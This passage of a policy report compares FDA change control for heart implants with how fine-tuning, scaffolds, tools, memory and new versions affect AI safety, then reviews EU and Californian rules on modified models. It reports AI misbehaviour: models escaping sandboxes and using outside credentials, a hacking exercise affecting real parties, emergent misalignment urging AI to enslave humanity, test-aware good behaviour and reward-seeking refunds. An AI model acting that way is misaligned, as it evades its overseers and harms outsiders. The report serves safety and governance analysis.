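Surgeons might notice the same benefit from either version, but only the higher limit weakens a protection the FDA had relied on. An AI developer could likewise distinguish making a filter more accurate from allowing more harmful material through it.

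The fourth question covers changes to what a device can detect. If a maker modifies the algorithm that warns intensive-care staff of life-threatening heart rhythms, it must submit the change, because the monitor may miss different events or raise different false alarms. The amount of altered code is a poor guide to whether a change needs submission. For example, a new company logo may affect many parts of the program without needing one. A complete rewrite of a central algorithm may need a submission even if the maker claims the same performance, because it could affect performance indirectly. Retraining a neural network is more like such a rewrite than a patch, since engineers cannot confine the effects to a few known lines.

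### What the record of heart implants shows

Pacemakers and implanted defibrillators have changed many times under their original approvals. *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, JAMA, 2014) reports 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements between 1979 and 2012. The median original approval had 50 supplements and stayed active for 15 years. Of the 64 supplements the FDA approved by the 180-day route from 2010 to 2012, only 15 included new clinical data.

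Implants in use may differ greatly from the versions originally tested on patients, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (2014). The total number of supplements (applications to change an approved device) overstates these differences, since many concern only manufacturing. McCarthy's *Quality of evidence behind FDA approvals varies widely* reports that the yearly number rose from 77 to 704 in a decade. But when Rome and colleagues excluded manufacturing changes that did not alter the design, they found a stable average of 2.6 supplements a year for each approval, so the growth must have come from manufacturing changes and a larger number of active approvals. Even so, 2,163 supplements, or 37% of the total, altered a device's design or materials.

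Two of these design changes ended in large recalls of defibrillator leads, the wires that carry a shock to the heart. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis and St. Jude Medical's Riata were thin leads, which seemed easier to implant and less likely to cause blood clots in a vein. But the Fidelis was prone to fracture, and the Riata's insulation degraded over time. About 495,000 patients received the recalled leads, according to *Transvenous Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillator (ICD) Lead Performance*.

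Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023) point out in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* that the Fidelis and Riata leads both entered the market as supplements to devices the FDA approved in the mid-1990s. The Fidelis took the 180-day route, and the Riata took the real-time route, which is meant for minor changes. The recalls came in 2007 and 2011, after several deaths linked to the leads. According to DAIC's *Some Cardiac Devices Approved Without Updated Clinical Data* (2014), companies had not tested the recalled components in human trials before approval because the components were design changes to devices already on the market.

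A trial might not have revealed the faults either. Doctors accept that about 0.5% of leads will fail each year, according to *Remarkably high and accelerating failure rate of a widely used implantable cardioverter-defibrillator*. In a one-year trial with 200 patients, researchers would expect one failure from an acceptable lead and two from one that failed twice as often, and they could not tell that difference from chance. According to McCarthy, Rome and colleagues argue that laboratory tests are often better than trials because a machine can simulate years of wear on a lead fairly quickly. Their argument is a good one when the failures are slow and mechanical, provided the test reproduces the stresses that will break the lead in use.

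Dubin and colleagues studied 373 high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2019, along with their 10,776 supplements. About two-thirds of the supplements were notices of manufacturing changes. Of the 1,635 supplements for design changes, 997 went through the real-time route and only 18 through the panel-track route, the one that always requires clinical data. Yet faulty design was the most common cause of recall, accounting for 56 of 193 recalls and 23 of the 43 in the most serious class.

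Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. This does not prove that the changes caused the recalls. Doctors may use some devices more than others, which could expose more faults and give the makers more reasons to change the design. A maker repairing a faulty device will also file more supplements.

The FDA's public records seldom show whether an approved change caused a later problem. In 2010, the FDA approved a design change to the bend relief, a part of the HeartMate II implanted heart pump. Two years later, the pump was under recall because bend reliefs were coming loose, but the recall entry in the FDA's database did not mention the earlier change. Investigators of an AI incident would face the same problem if the developer had not recorded which version was running and what had changed in it.

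The main argument for supplements is that they bring improvements to patients sooner, because the FDA can review a small change quickly and cheaply. In 2006, for example, St. Jude released a version of its Riata lead with an extra protective coating. Wires had worn through the insulation in 19% to 28% of the earlier leads, but in fewer than 1% of the coated ones, according to Tsurugi, Koyama and colleagues (2021), in *Defibrillation failure with an electrical short circuit caused by internal insulation breach*. If every new coating had needed a large trial, patients might have kept receiving the older lead for longer. Still, the same paper describes a coated lead that failed because its insulation broke down on the inside.

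Rome and colleagues call for closer surveillance of devices after approval, but do not conclude that the FDA reviews supplements badly. Dubin and colleagues also want closer surveillance, and regard supplements as essential for getting improvements to patients. Such surveillance has been patchy. Another family of defibrillator leads, Biotronik's Linox, also failed often, but the public learned of this only from small registries independent of the manufacturer. Dubin and colleagues recommend putting each implant's identification code into the patient's medical record so that hospitals can trace a faulty model.

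## What different changes do to an AI system

The size and cost of a change are poor predictors of how it affects the safety of an AI system. A short, cheap round of fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, while replacing an agent's whole scaffold sometimes makes almost no difference to how many tasks it completes. Size and cost are still attractive criteria for change control because developers can measure them easily, and some laws use the amount of computing used for a modification to decide whether the result counts as a new model.

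Safety depends both on what a system can do and on how well its safeguards hold, and researchers have mostly studied these separately. Studies of fine-tuning tend to measure refusals and misbehaviour, while studies of scaffolds, tools and computing budgets tend to measure success at coding or office work. So there is good evidence that fine-tuning can damage safeguards and that scaffolds can add capability, but much less on whether a new scaffold also changes what a model will refuse.

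### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Researchers usually test refusals by sending a model a fixed set of harmful requests and having a second language model judge the answers. The result is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = unsafe answers / harmful requests.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can raise the rate in models where it starts close to zero, even when the training data contains no harmful content and no examples of refusals.

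The training objective gives part of the explanation. If x is a request in the new data, y the answer the trainer wants and θ the model's weights, fine-tuning looks for the weights that minimise

L(θ) = −average of log π(y | x, θ),

where π(y | x, θ) is the probability that a model with those weights gives answer y to request x. The loss falls as the wanted answers become more likely. It has no term for refusals, so nothing in the training stops them from weakening while the model gets better at its new task.

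Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, though training on harmful material did more damage. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar loss of safety in models that take sound as input.

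According to *When Safety Routing Breaks*, refusals depend on a mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests towards a refusal, and harmless fine-tuning disrupts it. If the rest of the safety training survives, that would explain why refusals break so easily and why developers can restore them.

RefusalGuard is designed to prevent the damage by restricting fine-tuning so that it preserves the internal patterns behind refusals. It kept the models much safer in the maths experiment, but it can reduce performance somewhat. In one of the paper's comparisons, a model trained this way solved 63.5% of the maths problems, compared with 72.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

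A maths update can weaken a model's refusals, even though an engineer screening it would probably judge it unrelated to safety. The size of the effect on a frontier model is less clear, because these experiments used small models, and a developer can mix refusals into the new data or keep separate filters running. Still, a developer that has not retested refusals after fine-tuning has no good reason to assume they are intact.

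### Emergent misalignment

A model with weaker refusals is more willing to help people who ask for something harmful. Emergent misalignment is a broader fault in which training on one narrow kind of bad work makes a model misbehave on other subjects, even when the user asks an ordinary question. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, and some of the answers recommended that AI enslave humanity.

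Larger and newer models can show the effect too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

The change to the weights can be tiny. Researchers often fine-tune a model by training a small adapter and leaving the original weights unchanged. In a 5,000 by 5,000 grid of weights, full training can alter 25 million numbers, while the smallest adapter, called rank-1, contains only 10,000. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that even a single rank-1 adapter can produce emergent misalignment, and notes that the effect appears across model families and sizes.

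The effect of training on bad work depends greatly on how the data present it. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts. A reviewer who looked only at the code therefore could not tell a dangerous training set from a fairly safe one.

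One explanation is that competent but harmful work is evidence about the kind of author who produced it, so training on it shifts the model towards imitating such an author, which affects its answers on every subject. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this idea by looking at activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. The researchers found a pattern that existed before any fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of training data had in common. Removing the pattern from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model, which had received no harmful training, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

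These two results are good evidence that the pattern causes the misbehaviour in the model the researchers studied. But the effect of removing the pattern depended on where they removed it. When they removed it from the weight updates, 26.6% of answers were still misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the reason for such broad effects as unresolved, partly because researchers have used different training setups and cannot easily test their explanations against one another.

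More careful fine-tuning may not stop a model from behaving badly outside the task it is trained on. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They also found that the activations a test question produced before fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned the answer would be afterwards. Developers might use such predictions to choose what to retest after a change.

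Repairs have only partly worked. The researchers who fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B tried steering, which adds a pattern to a model's activations while it answers. They used a pattern associated with honesty, taken from the original model. Steering reduced the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% with one method and to 20.8% with another.

On a separate honesty test, fine-tuning had lowered the model's score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and the same steering raised it to 79.4% or 74.6%. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that the repaired model was better than the approved one, although at least a fifth of its answers on the other test were still misaligned.

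A developer needs to compare the new model with its baseline on several kinds of behaviour. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* covers eight, and it pairs each harmful fine-tune with a similar harmless one. If a model misbehaves in 2% of answers before training, 5% after harmless training and 12% after harmful training, then fine-tuning itself accounts for three of the ten added percentage points and the harmful content for the other seven. A developer who tested only the final model would see the 12% but could not separate these two effects.

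These experiments don't measure how often commercial fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment, because the researchers deliberately chose harmful data. A company that trains a model on its own invoices probably has more reason to worry about how fine-tuning affects refusals than about emergent misalignment. The risk of that misalignment is greater in fields such as programming and finance, where bad work can look competent and get into a training set unnoticed.

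### Scaffolds and tools

Developers can also make a system more capable without changing its weights. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common measure for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If a scaffold raises a model's score as much as using five times the training compute would have, its compute-equivalent gain is 5. They estimated a gain above 5 for most of the techniques they surveyed and above 20 for some. The techniques included prompts, tools and scaffolds as well as some fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

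These estimates come from published results, not new experiments. Each figure also applies to a particular task, so a gain of 20 on maths problems does not mean a gain of 20 on other tasks. But the estimates showed early on that a threshold based on training cost could miss large changes in capability.

Recent comparisons hold the model fixed and change the scaffold, which many researchers call a harness. Some of the differences in score are large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a specialised coding scaffold and 34% with a general-purpose one. GPT-5, at its medium setting, scored 46% and 12% with the same two scaffolds.

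Other studies find that the scaffold has little effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds. The choice of task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold only 0.3%. However, one model, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one scaffold than in the others.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, partly because shares of variance make differences in success rates look small. If half of all attempts succeed, a gap of 5 percentage points between two equally used scaffolds explains only 0.25% of the variance, and even a gap of 34 points explains about 12%. The scaffolds also differed less in the second study, because all three were suited to coding. Replacing one good coding scaffold with another will probably change the success rate only modestly, but replacing an unsuitable one could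 double it.

Scaffolds may matter less for stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, but only 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. This comparison is limited because the Opus range combines two models, and a system that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. Opus 4.5 alone varied by 9.5 points between two harnesses in the figures collected in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*.

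*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) treats it as contested whether stronger models gain more or less from a better scaffold. It cites a comparison of ten models in which the stronger ones gained less when repairing known faults in code but more on open-ended programming work. If that pattern holds, tests on short, well-defined tasks will underestimate what a new scaffold does for a strong model on a long project.

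A system's average score can also stay the same when its abilities change. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that scaffolds can alter which tasks an agent solves without improving its overall score. A new scaffold might let an agent solve ten tasks it used to fail, and make it fail ten it used to solve. If the ten new successes all involved breaking into computers, a reviewer who checked only the average would miss the new ability.

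The same paper measures how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, but 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, which tests web browsing. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.004 to 0.577, but it is low enough that a developer should be wary of assuming that a result from one scaffold will carry over to another.

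Small tests make it hard to separate these effects from luck. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o solved 10 of 15 customer-service tasks with one scaffold and 6 with another, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The lower-scoring scaffold, which alternates written reasoning with tool calls, also scored worst with both other models. The difference may therefore be real, but all three models faced the same 15 tasks.

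Removing tools can make an AI agent more capable. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* describes how the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Models can lose time choosing among tools they do not need. A rule that required review only when tools were added would not have covered this change.

Tools and permissions matter for safety even when they leave test scores unchanged, because they determine what a system's mistakes can affect. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the testers had turned off its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment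 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Without internet access, the same model could have behaved just as badly, but it would have had far fewer ways to affect anyone outside the test.

### Run-time computing

A larger computing budget lets a system reason for longer, make more attempts or check its work. The benefit of extra attempts is easy to calculate in a simple case. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

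1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a hacking task 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Testers who allowed one attempt and an attacker who can make ten would reach different conclusions about the model, even though it has not changed.

The formula overstates the gain if the attempts share a weakness. For example, a model that lacks a necessary fact may fail a thousand times. A person or program must also recognise the successful attempt. This is easy when a program passes its tests or a password works, but much harder when the product is a business plan. Unfortunately, success is easy to recognise in many hacking tasks.

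In 2024, OpenAI published an early measurement of how extra attempts affected its reasoning model o1's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition. The model solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 answers. The last 10 points required about 16 times as many attempts as the 64-answer method. A tenfold increase in attempts may therefore improve results a lot or only slightly, depending on how many the system was already using.

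The scaffold can also change how many tasks a model solves within a given budget. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. At those rates, the same token budget would cover twice as many solved tasks in the first scaffold. The scaffold made little difference to GLM-5.3, which used 3.5 to 3.7 million tokens in all three scaffolds.

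*BankerToolBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in investment-banking work when it compared three scaffolds, each with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The choice of scaffold had a fairly modest effect on quality but a substantial one on running time, and none of the three was consistently best. If testers set a time limit, a faster scaffold could therefore make a system look more capable even if its work would be no better without the limit.

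### Memory and learning in use

Most continual learning in deployed products happens in stored memory rather than in the model's weights. The evidence on how either kind of learning affects safety comes mainly from research agents.

In a typical design, an agent saves the steps that earned good feedback and retrieves them when a similar job comes up. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how this can change an agent's behaviour without any attack, because the agent can repeat an action that worked in one case in others where it is unsafe. Agents that build or download their own tools run a similar risk, because they may keep reusing a tool that nobody has checked for the new purpose.

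Agents can become less safe just by accumulating memories of harmless tasks. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested this in a simulated household, measuring the attack success rate every 20 steps as agents accumulated such memories. The rate rose sharply in the early steps and stayed high, and none of the models returned to its initial level of safety. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

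Testers could catch much of the damage from an early rise with a short trial before release. But safety can also decline late and suddenly. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a simulated service agent that stayed safe until round 60, when its safety collapsed. If its operator had tested it every 50 rounds, the agent would have run unsafely for 40 rounds before the next test at round 100.

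An agent with memory can also learn to pursue good ratings even when this conflicts with its real job. A customer-service agent might learn that refunds please customers and start giving them to people who are not entitled to them. In one set of experiments in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, agents with access to past successes and failures behaved unsafely in some cases, while the same models without memory never did. This suggests that deleting the memory would stop the unsafe behavior, unless the agent had already used the memory to change something else.

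The paper also found that safety decayed cumulatively when agents updated the model itself, while memory could cause an abrupt change after particular incidents. Training a neural network on new material may also overwrite older skills, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The loss of refusals after fine-tuning resembles this, but if *When Safety Routing Breaks* is right, the ability to refuse may be partly inaccessible rather than gone. Restoring the earlier weights would reverse either kind of loss, but it would also remove anything useful the model had learned since.

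The risk is probably greater in research agents than in commercial products in some respects, because research agents often store and reuse experience with little filtering, while a commercial product can restrict what enters memory. But the experiments run for only a few hundred steps, and a popular product's memories may build up for months. Researchers have not yet measured this drift well in frontier systems that keep their normal safeguards.

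### The Mythos versions

Revisions can also make a system safer. Anthropic tests whether its agents will go outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit the files, tools and networks they can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

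Anthropic's main test of this kind is called Siren. Each scenario gives the agent a routine job and places something useful outside the sandbox, such as a password or an imitation internet service. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never authorise the agent to leave the sandbox. Siren has 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, and the models run without the finished products' safeguards. 杨 (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, that Anthropic separately counts trying to reach outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation.

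By the last measure, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in 0.6% to 1.6%. The 39% for Mythos 5 is probably higher than 25.8% because it includes uses that the agent had some reason to think acceptable. The newest models are much less likely to misuse what they find, but they still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, which *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) also reports. An operator therefore still cannot rely on them to stay inside.

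Anthropic does not fully know why the newer models improved. Training on examples that involve limits and permissions may have helped. The models may also be better at recognising tests and behave well when they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, on the forum LessWrong) points out that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

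A rough calculation suggests that the increase in awareness cannot explain the whole improvement. The share of transcripts without such awareness fell from 65% to 57%, or by about an eighth. If the models misbehaved only when unaware of a test, and nothing else had changed, misuse in Siren would have fallen from 12.7% to about 11.1%, but it fell to 1.6% or less. However, the calculation applies awareness figures from the audit to Siren, and Mythos 5.2 may recognise Siren as a test more often than it recognises the audit scenarios.

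Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested in the hacking exercise, but they have a similar disagreement about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The cause matters for approval because improvements from training should carry over to real use, unlike good behaviour that models show only in tests.

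A revision can also improve one property and worsen another. Mythos 5.1 misused outside resources about half as often as Mythos 5, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompts that instructed it to assert things it knew to be false.

Mythos 5.2 behaved better in the sandbox and was also better at finding security flaws. It rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, and an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in Mozilla's scans.

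 A better-behaved model can thus be more useful to an attacker who gets past its safeguards.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse in Fable, the version open to everyone. Those safeguards changed between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and in early testing the newer version blocked about 55% fewer requests. Anthropic considers the new filters as robust as the old ones. If they are, most of the eliminated blocks were false alarms. The drop alone cannot confirm this, because a weaker filter would also block fewer requests.

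The simplest improvement in the Siren results was a change to the system prompt. When Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and its rules, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) also describes a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and an automatic check on each action before it runs. With all three measures in place, misuse fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

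With these protections in its prompt, Mythos 5 misbehaved less often in the test than Mythos 5.2 did without them. A deployer who deleted a few sentences from the prompt could therefore lose much of the protection, even though the change would cost nothing and leave the weights untouched.

### Kinds of change compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the experiments above. "Cost" means the cost of making the change, compared with training a frontier model.

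| Kind of change | Cost | Typical effect on capability | Typical effect on safeguards | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Low | Better at the new task | Often weakens refusals | Strong for small open models, limited for frontier systems |
| Fine-tuning on narrow, harmful data | Low | Learns the narrow task | Can cause misbehaviour on unrelated subjects | Strong that it happens, weak on how often it happens by accident |
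| System prompt | Almost none | Varies | Can greatly reduce misbehaviour; removing the wording could bring it back | Moderate, mainly from one developer's tests |
| Scaffold | Low to moderate | From almost nothing to a doubling of success | Largely unmeasured | Strong for coding, weaker for other work |
| Tools and permissions | Low | Usually extends what the system can do, but surplus tools can hurt | Widens the harm that a mistake can cause | Moderate, from a few tests and incidents |
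| Run-time computing | Low to set up, then rises with use | Large gains where success is easy to check | Largely unmeasured | Strong for maths, weaker for open-ended work |
| Memory and stored skills | Low | Meant to improve repeated tasks | Can weaken safety, gradually or suddenly | Moderate, from research agents |
| Weight updates during use | Low for each update | Meant to improve with experience | Can cause a cumulative loss of safety | Weak for frontier systems |
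| New model version | Moderate to very high | Usually better | Can improve some properties and worsen others | Moderate, but test awareness complicates the results |

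## When the law treats a modified model as new

The European Union's AI Act and the American state laws on frontier AI all rely on the amount of computing used in training to decide which duties apply. The EU also uses this measure to help decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties of its own. Computing is easy to measure, but the fine-tuning experiments showed that it is a poor guide to how much a change affects safety.

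### The European one-third rule

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market under its own name. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

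The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm summary Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Since these are hard to measure, the guidelines add an indicative test. If C is the computing used to train the original model and M the computing used to modify it, the modifier becomes a provider when

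M > C / 3.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, which puts the threshold at about 1.7 × 10^25. A business that fine-tunes the model with 10^22 operations has used 0.02% of the original computing, and would have to use about 1,700 times as many operations as it did to reach the threshold. If one Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is a reasonable assumption, the fine-tune takes about 7,000 hours of chip time and reaching the threshold takes about 12 million hours.

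Developers often keep their training compute secret. A modifier that cannot be expected to know or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fallback threshold of a third of 10^25 operations if that model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. The guidelines use 10^23 operations as the approximate training compute at which a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose.

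| Original model | Does the modifier know C? | Line for the modifier | Line compared with a fine-tune of 10^22 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 operations, systemic risk | Yes | 1.7 × 10^25 | About 1,700 times as large |
| 5 × 10^25 operations, systemic risk | No | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 330 times |
| 5 × 10^24 operations, no systemic risk | Yes | 1.7 × 10^24 | About 170 times |
| 5 × 10^24 operations, no systemic risk | No | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 3 times |

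If a modifier lacks the figure, the fallback makes the rule 5 times stricter for the larger model and 50 times stricter for the smaller one. The business's fine-tune is still below every threshold in the table.

The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. It also limits their documentation duties to the changes they made and the new training data they used. A hospital group that used enough compute to become a provider would not have to reconstruct how the original developer trained the model.

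The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But they show how the Commission intends to enforce it, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. The Commission also says that each case needs its own assessment, so a fine-tune that used little compute but made a model far more dangerous might in principle count as a significant change. A company that stays below the one-third threshold has little reason to expect this, because the Commission has presented that figure so firmly as the test.

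### The original provider and the Code of Practice

The one-third rule does not apply to the model's original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the developer's later work on a model is part of that model's life cycle and never creates a new one. The developer in the example could spend another 2 × 10^25 operations on its model and it would legally remain the same model, but an outside company that did the same would become a provider.

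This arrangement makes sense only if the developer's duties continue to apply as the model changes. The Act requires providers to keep their documentation up to date throughout the model's life cycle. For models with systemic risk, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives more detail. A provider may decline to follow the Code, but it must then show the Commission that it complies with the Act in another adequate way.

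The Code's safety and security chapter asks providers to set trigger points for lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, between full risk assessments. Providers can base these on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, run-time compute or the tools available to the model. For example, a provider might run an automated hacking test every month and again whenever it doubles the model's run-time compute.

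A provider must also write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and which conditions would invalidate that conclusion. The provider must update it when there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more run-time computing and a material change in how people use the model. A developer that gave its model a browser might have to update the report even if it did not change the weights.

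The deadline depends on the reason for the update. A provider that deliberately changes a model on the market in a way that requires an update must complete the new risk assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. If a discovery, such as a serious incident, prompts the update, the provider has a "reasonable" time. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It must give the AI Office access to any update within five business days of confirming it.

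This is similar to the nuclear rule, except that the provider does not need the AI Office's permission to release the change. The provider reassesses the risk itself, decides whether the risk is acceptable and sends in the report.

The Code lets a provider do without outside evaluators and skip the six-monthly update for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must know the reference model well and have good reason to consider it safe, normally because it has been through the full assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of the relevant dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences or minor increases that hardly affect the risk. The provider must also have no reason to expect new kinds of harm, or greater risk from any known difference between the two models.

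This relief frees testers to work on riskier changes, and it is probably justified for many updates. But a provider can overlook a difference it has not tested for. If fine-tuning on maths weakened a model's refusals but left its scores on hacking and biology benchmarks unchanged, the capability comparison would look reassuring, and the provider would notice the problem only if it also retested refusals.

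### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act also uses the term "substantial modification" in a separate set of rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These rules do not yet fully apply. The provider of such a system must first carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

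A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the requirements covered by that assessment. An unplanned change to the system's assessed purpose also counts. Either kind of change requires a new conformity assessment. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties.

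This test does not depend on how much compute the modification uses. A recruitment firm might use a small fine-tune, or only a new system prompt, to turn a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants. The firm would be far below the one-third compute threshold and would not become the provider of a new model, but it could become the provider of a high-risk system because it gave the chatbot a high-risk purpose.

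For systems that keep learning, changes do not count as substantial modifications under the Act if the provider described them in advance and the first assessment covered them. The FDA's predetermined change control plans for medical devices work in much the same way.

These rules track the effects of a change better than the one-third rule does, but only for certain uses. Under the Act, most high-risk systems qualify because of the job they do. If a change made an ordinary chatbot comply with requests for help with a cyberattack, that would not make it a high-risk system, so the definition of substantial modification would not apply.

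### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Developers must post the report on their websites by the time of deployment, according to the National Law Review. The law imposes no waiting period and does not require the state to approve the change.

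California's SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough for a new report. These developers write the criteria as well as apply them, whereas Southern California Edison, which also judged its own change at San Onofre, had to apply eight criteria that the NRC had written.

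One argument for leaving the term open is that a definition written in 2025 might have focused on fine-tuning and left out memory. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback of an open term is that two developers could make the same change, and only one would have to report it.

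SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). An update can therefore bring a model under the law. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the updated model is a frontier model. The addition is 22% of the original computing, so another company that carried it out would not become a new provider in Europe.

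The law is less clear about small companies that fine-tune a frontier model someone else trained. It covers anyone who "trained or initiated the training of" a frontier model, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A literal reader might count a short fine-tune as training and add the original developer's 10^26 operations to the total. That reading would cover thousands of small businesses, but the Forum describes the law as aimed at a select set of developers, and a court would probably hesitate to read it so broadly.

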